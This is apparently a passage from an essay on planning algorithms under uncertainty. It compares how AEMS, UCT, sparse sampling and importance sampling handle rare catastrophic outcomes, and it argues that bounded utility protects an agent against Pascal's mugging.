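*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey that Ross and colleagues first published in 2008, compares this with two older rules. Satia and Lave's 1973 rule uses the same product but covers every action that the limits have not ruled out. Washington's 1997 rule covers only the most promising actions but leaves out probability and discounting. In the test, a robot crosses a grid with eight rocks. It can check a rock from a distance with an unreliable sensor, and it earns a reward for each good rock it samples. Each program had one second to plan each action.

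| Rule | Share of the initial gap removed per step | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Satia and Lave | 4% | 7.35 |
| Washington | 33% | 18.43 |
| AEMS | 52% | 20.75 |

Satia and Lave's rule failed even in a problem with no rare events, because it favoured probable branches. The robot's movements always succeed, so a path of movements has probability 1, while each result of checking a rock starts with a probability of 1/2. The program therefore kept putting paths of movements first and never explored what would happen after a check, so the robot drove off the grid without sampling anything.

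With tighter lower limits at the start, the same rule scored 19.09 and AEMS scored 21.37, so the tighter limits made up most of the loss. AEMS is also guaranteed to find, in finite time, an action within any chosen tolerance of the best.

### What sampling misses

These methods need the probability of each branch. Many planners have only a simulator, which they run many times and average the results. Probable outcomes then turn up most often, whether or not they matter. The chance that an event of probability p never appears in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n, so an event with probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

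| Samples | Chance that the event never appears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

If an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers utility by 100, it lowers expected utility by 0.1. A planner that takes 100 samples will usually miss the event and estimate this reduction as zero. If the event appears, it makes up at least 1% of the sample, so the planner estimates a reduction of at least 1. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but no single estimate is close.

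Leaving out outcomes does less harm in dice games, where no roll is very improbable and scores are bounded. In *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues sampled a few rolls at each chance node, then ran the Star1 or Star2 search algorithm on the smaller tree. Across four games, the sampling programs consistently beat the versions that considered every roll, because they could look further ahead in the same time.

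### Why the guarantees depend on the reward range

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that sampling can find a nearly optimal action even when there are infinitely many states. For each action, their algorithm draws C possible next states from a simulator. It repeats this from each of those states, down to a fixed depth, and then works backward using averages. The required C doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows slightly faster than the square of the ratio of V_max, the largest total reward possible, to the tolerance. If V_max increases 100-fold and the tolerance stays the same, each action needs more than 10,000 times as many samples at every level of the tree.

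The number of samples a planner needs depends on the range of the utility function. For large n, there is about a 37% chance that n samples will miss an event of probability 1/n, and such an event can change the expected utility by as much as the range divided by n. To be reasonably sure of an accurate estimate, the planner therefore needs at least roughly as many samples as the range divided by the acceptable error, and no finite number is enough if the range is infinite.

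UCT, a popular planning method, also samples chance outcomes according to their probabilities. At each choice node, it simulates the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(log n / m),

where n is the number of visits to the node and m is the number of times it has tried that action there. The second term ensures that the program keeps returning to actions it has seldom tried. Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that UCT eventually converges on the best action. But in the worst case, the number of simulations before its guarantee becomes meaningful grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the search.

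The constant c has to suit the range of rewards. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, tested this rule on a choice between two slot machines, one losing about 30 units per play and the other about 70. A constant of 50 worked well. When they gave each machine a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units instead, a program with the same constant chose the better machine only about 60% of the time. A constant of 400 suited the new machines but was wasteful with the old ones.

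Kim and colleagues proposed three remedies:

- switching between a small and a large constant, depending on the results so far;
- modelling ordinary and catastrophic rewards separately;
- making extra copies of any simulation that comes close to a catastrophe.

They tested the three remedies on rerouting a drone to avoid other aircraft after it loses its GPS signal. Switching constants scored 24% above the average of the methods tested, and using separate models scored 28% above it. Copying simulations improved every method it was combined with, by 2% to 16%. All three require someone to describe the catastrophe in advance, either by estimating roughly how bad it would be or by defining what counts as close to it.

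Sometimes the range is unknown. In *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Asai and Wissow (2024) consider planners that estimate the distance from each state to a goal, which may have no upper limit. A larger c doesn't solve the problem, because the range of the estimates varies between states. An earlier method of theirs replaced c with a quantity based on the standard deviation of the estimates seen so far. Their newer methods use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. With 10,000 evaluations, one of these solved about 16 more test problems than the earlier method.

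These methods adapt to the values that a planner has sampled, so if 1,000 samples have missed a disaster, it doesn't affect their standard deviation. A single dead end with an infinite estimated distance also causes trouble, because it makes the average for the whole tree infinite. Some planners therefore delete dead ends. This is harmless when every action has only one possible result and the agent can go another way. If actions had uncertain results, deleting dead ends would hide the risk of entering one.

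### Sampling important cases more often

In importance sampling, a planner deliberately samples some outcomes more often than they would occur, then gives those samples less weight to correct for this. In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (2020), Luo, Bai and colleagues added this method to a planner for problems with hidden states. In their simplest test, a tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10, but opening the right door when the tiger is there gives a reward of −10,000. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.

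Opening the right door without listening has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −90. If none of a planner's samples has the tiger on the right, the door looks like a sure gain of 10. The new planner, which uses importance sampling, put the tiger on the right in 60% of its samples and weighted each of those by 0.01/0.60, or 1/60. It was nearly optimal with 32 samples, while the ordinary version did not reach a comparable score with 500. On a mine-clearing task, importance sampling improved the average score from about −11 to −3.5. It made little difference on a larger version of the rock problem, which has no rare disasters.

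Importance sampling still needs a bound on rewards, because the error guarantee Luo and colleagues prove is proportional to the maximum reward multiplied by the largest possible sample weight. The planner also needs data on which cases to sample more often, which theirs got from 50,000 ordinary simulations before each task. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each simulation would have a 95% chance of appearing in none of them.

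### A model of how people sample

People may do something similar when they imagine what could happen. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) proposes that the chance of an outcome coming to mind is proportional to its actual probability times its extremity, the distance of its utility from a reference point. In this model, people think of extreme outcomes more often, then partly correct for this by giving them less weight.

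In one example, a person can play Russian roulette for a thrill worth 1 unit, with a one-in-six chance of death, which has a utility of −10^9. Someone who imagined outcomes according to their probabilities would need 51 samples to decline at least 99.99% of the time. With utility-weighted sampling, one sample is enough, because death almost always comes to mind first. If the chance of death were one in a million, someone sampling by probability would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of considering it.

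To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. The more extreme the event, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murders more than a hundredfold, and underestimated by about half how many people had moved home. This fits the model but doesn't show that utility-weighted memory is the cause. An earlier study found that people also overestimate the frequency of causes of death that get more media coverage.

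Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned about gambles from experience acted as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they were. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the rare outcome was also extreme. By contrast, participants in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* looked at rare outcomes disproportionately often when they could choose what to sample.

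Utility-weighted sampling protects people from Russian roulette, but it would expose an agent with unbounded utility to Pascal's mugger. Bostrom's Pascal has a 10^(−16) chance of gaining 10^18 happy days, which gives the reward a weight of 100, compared with about 1 for the loss of his wallet. The reward would therefore come to mind first 99% of the time, and a larger promise would make this even more likely. For the bounded agent who could gain at most 0.5 and whose wallet was worth 10^(−8), the reward would come to mind first about once in 200 million times. The planning papers do not discuss muggers, but any search that prioritizes large stakes, including theirs, will find the mugger's promise sooner if utility is unbounded.

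### An unbounded agent that stops early

An agent that searches the most probable branches first might stop before it reaches the mugger's promise. Every real agent has to stop somewhere, but this doesn't reliably replace a bound on utility. After N branches, any unexamined branch has a probability below 1/N, so an agent that can examine a billion branches acts as if it had a probability threshold of at most one in a billion. Unlike a deliberate threshold, this one falls whenever the agent gets a faster computer or more time, so whether Bostrom's Pascal hands over his wallet might depend on how long he has to think.

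Extra search time can also reverse the choice repeatedly. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure utility of 0 and a gamble whose branches have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, with utilities 4, −16, 64, −256 and so on. The table compares an agent that relies on the sum of the branches it has examined with one whose utilities are capped at 100 and −100.

| Branches examined | Sum with unbounded utility | Unbounded agent's choice | Limits with bounded utility |
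|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | gamble | −48 to 52 |
| 2 | −2 | sure option | −27 to 23 |
| 3 | 6 | gamble | −6.5 to 18.5 |
| 4 | −10 | sure option | −6.5 to 6 |
| 5 | 22 | gamble | −0.25 to 6 |
| 6 | −42 | sure option | −0.25 to 2.88 |
| 7 | 86 | gamble | 1.31 to 2.88 |

The bounded agent can stop after seven branches, because by then it has proved that the gamble is better. The unbounded agent reverses its preference with every branch it examines. After 20 branches, less than a millionth of the probability remains unexamined, but the sum is about −700,000 and the next branch will raise it to about 1.4 million.

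This gamble is artificial, but under the assumptions of de Blanc's theorem, the expected utility sums of an agent with an unbounded utility function and a universal prior also fail to converge. The agent's actions have no effect on the environments in his proof, so those environments cancel if the agent compares policies one environment at a time. A variation on his construction prevents this cancellation, although it is an inference from his proof and not part of the theorem. In the variation, some environments deliver the vast utility only if the agent raises its hand, and others only if it does not. Large differences then keep appearing in favor of each action, so the comparison between the two does not converge either.

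If an agent with an unbounded utility function ignores an extreme outcome only because its search hasn't reached it, that caution also depends on nobody mentioning the outcome. The mugger's promise in Pascal's mugging might be the quadrillionth most probable branch, but once he has made it, an agent that considers what people tell it will examine that branch next. The agent could refuse to let anyone influence its search order, but then it would also ignore an engineer who pointed out a rare but real fault in a bridge.

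A bounded agent can listen to both the mugger and the engineer. The limits S + rL and S + rU hold whatever order it examines the branches in, so a speaker who mentions only the favourable branches can't remove the unfavourable ones from the calculation. The agent can quickly turn the mugger down without working out what he has promised, because his promise is below its refusal threshold. If the fault the engineer reports has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reducing the agent's utility by 0.5, the expected loss is 50,000 times the value of the wallet, so the agent examines that branch.
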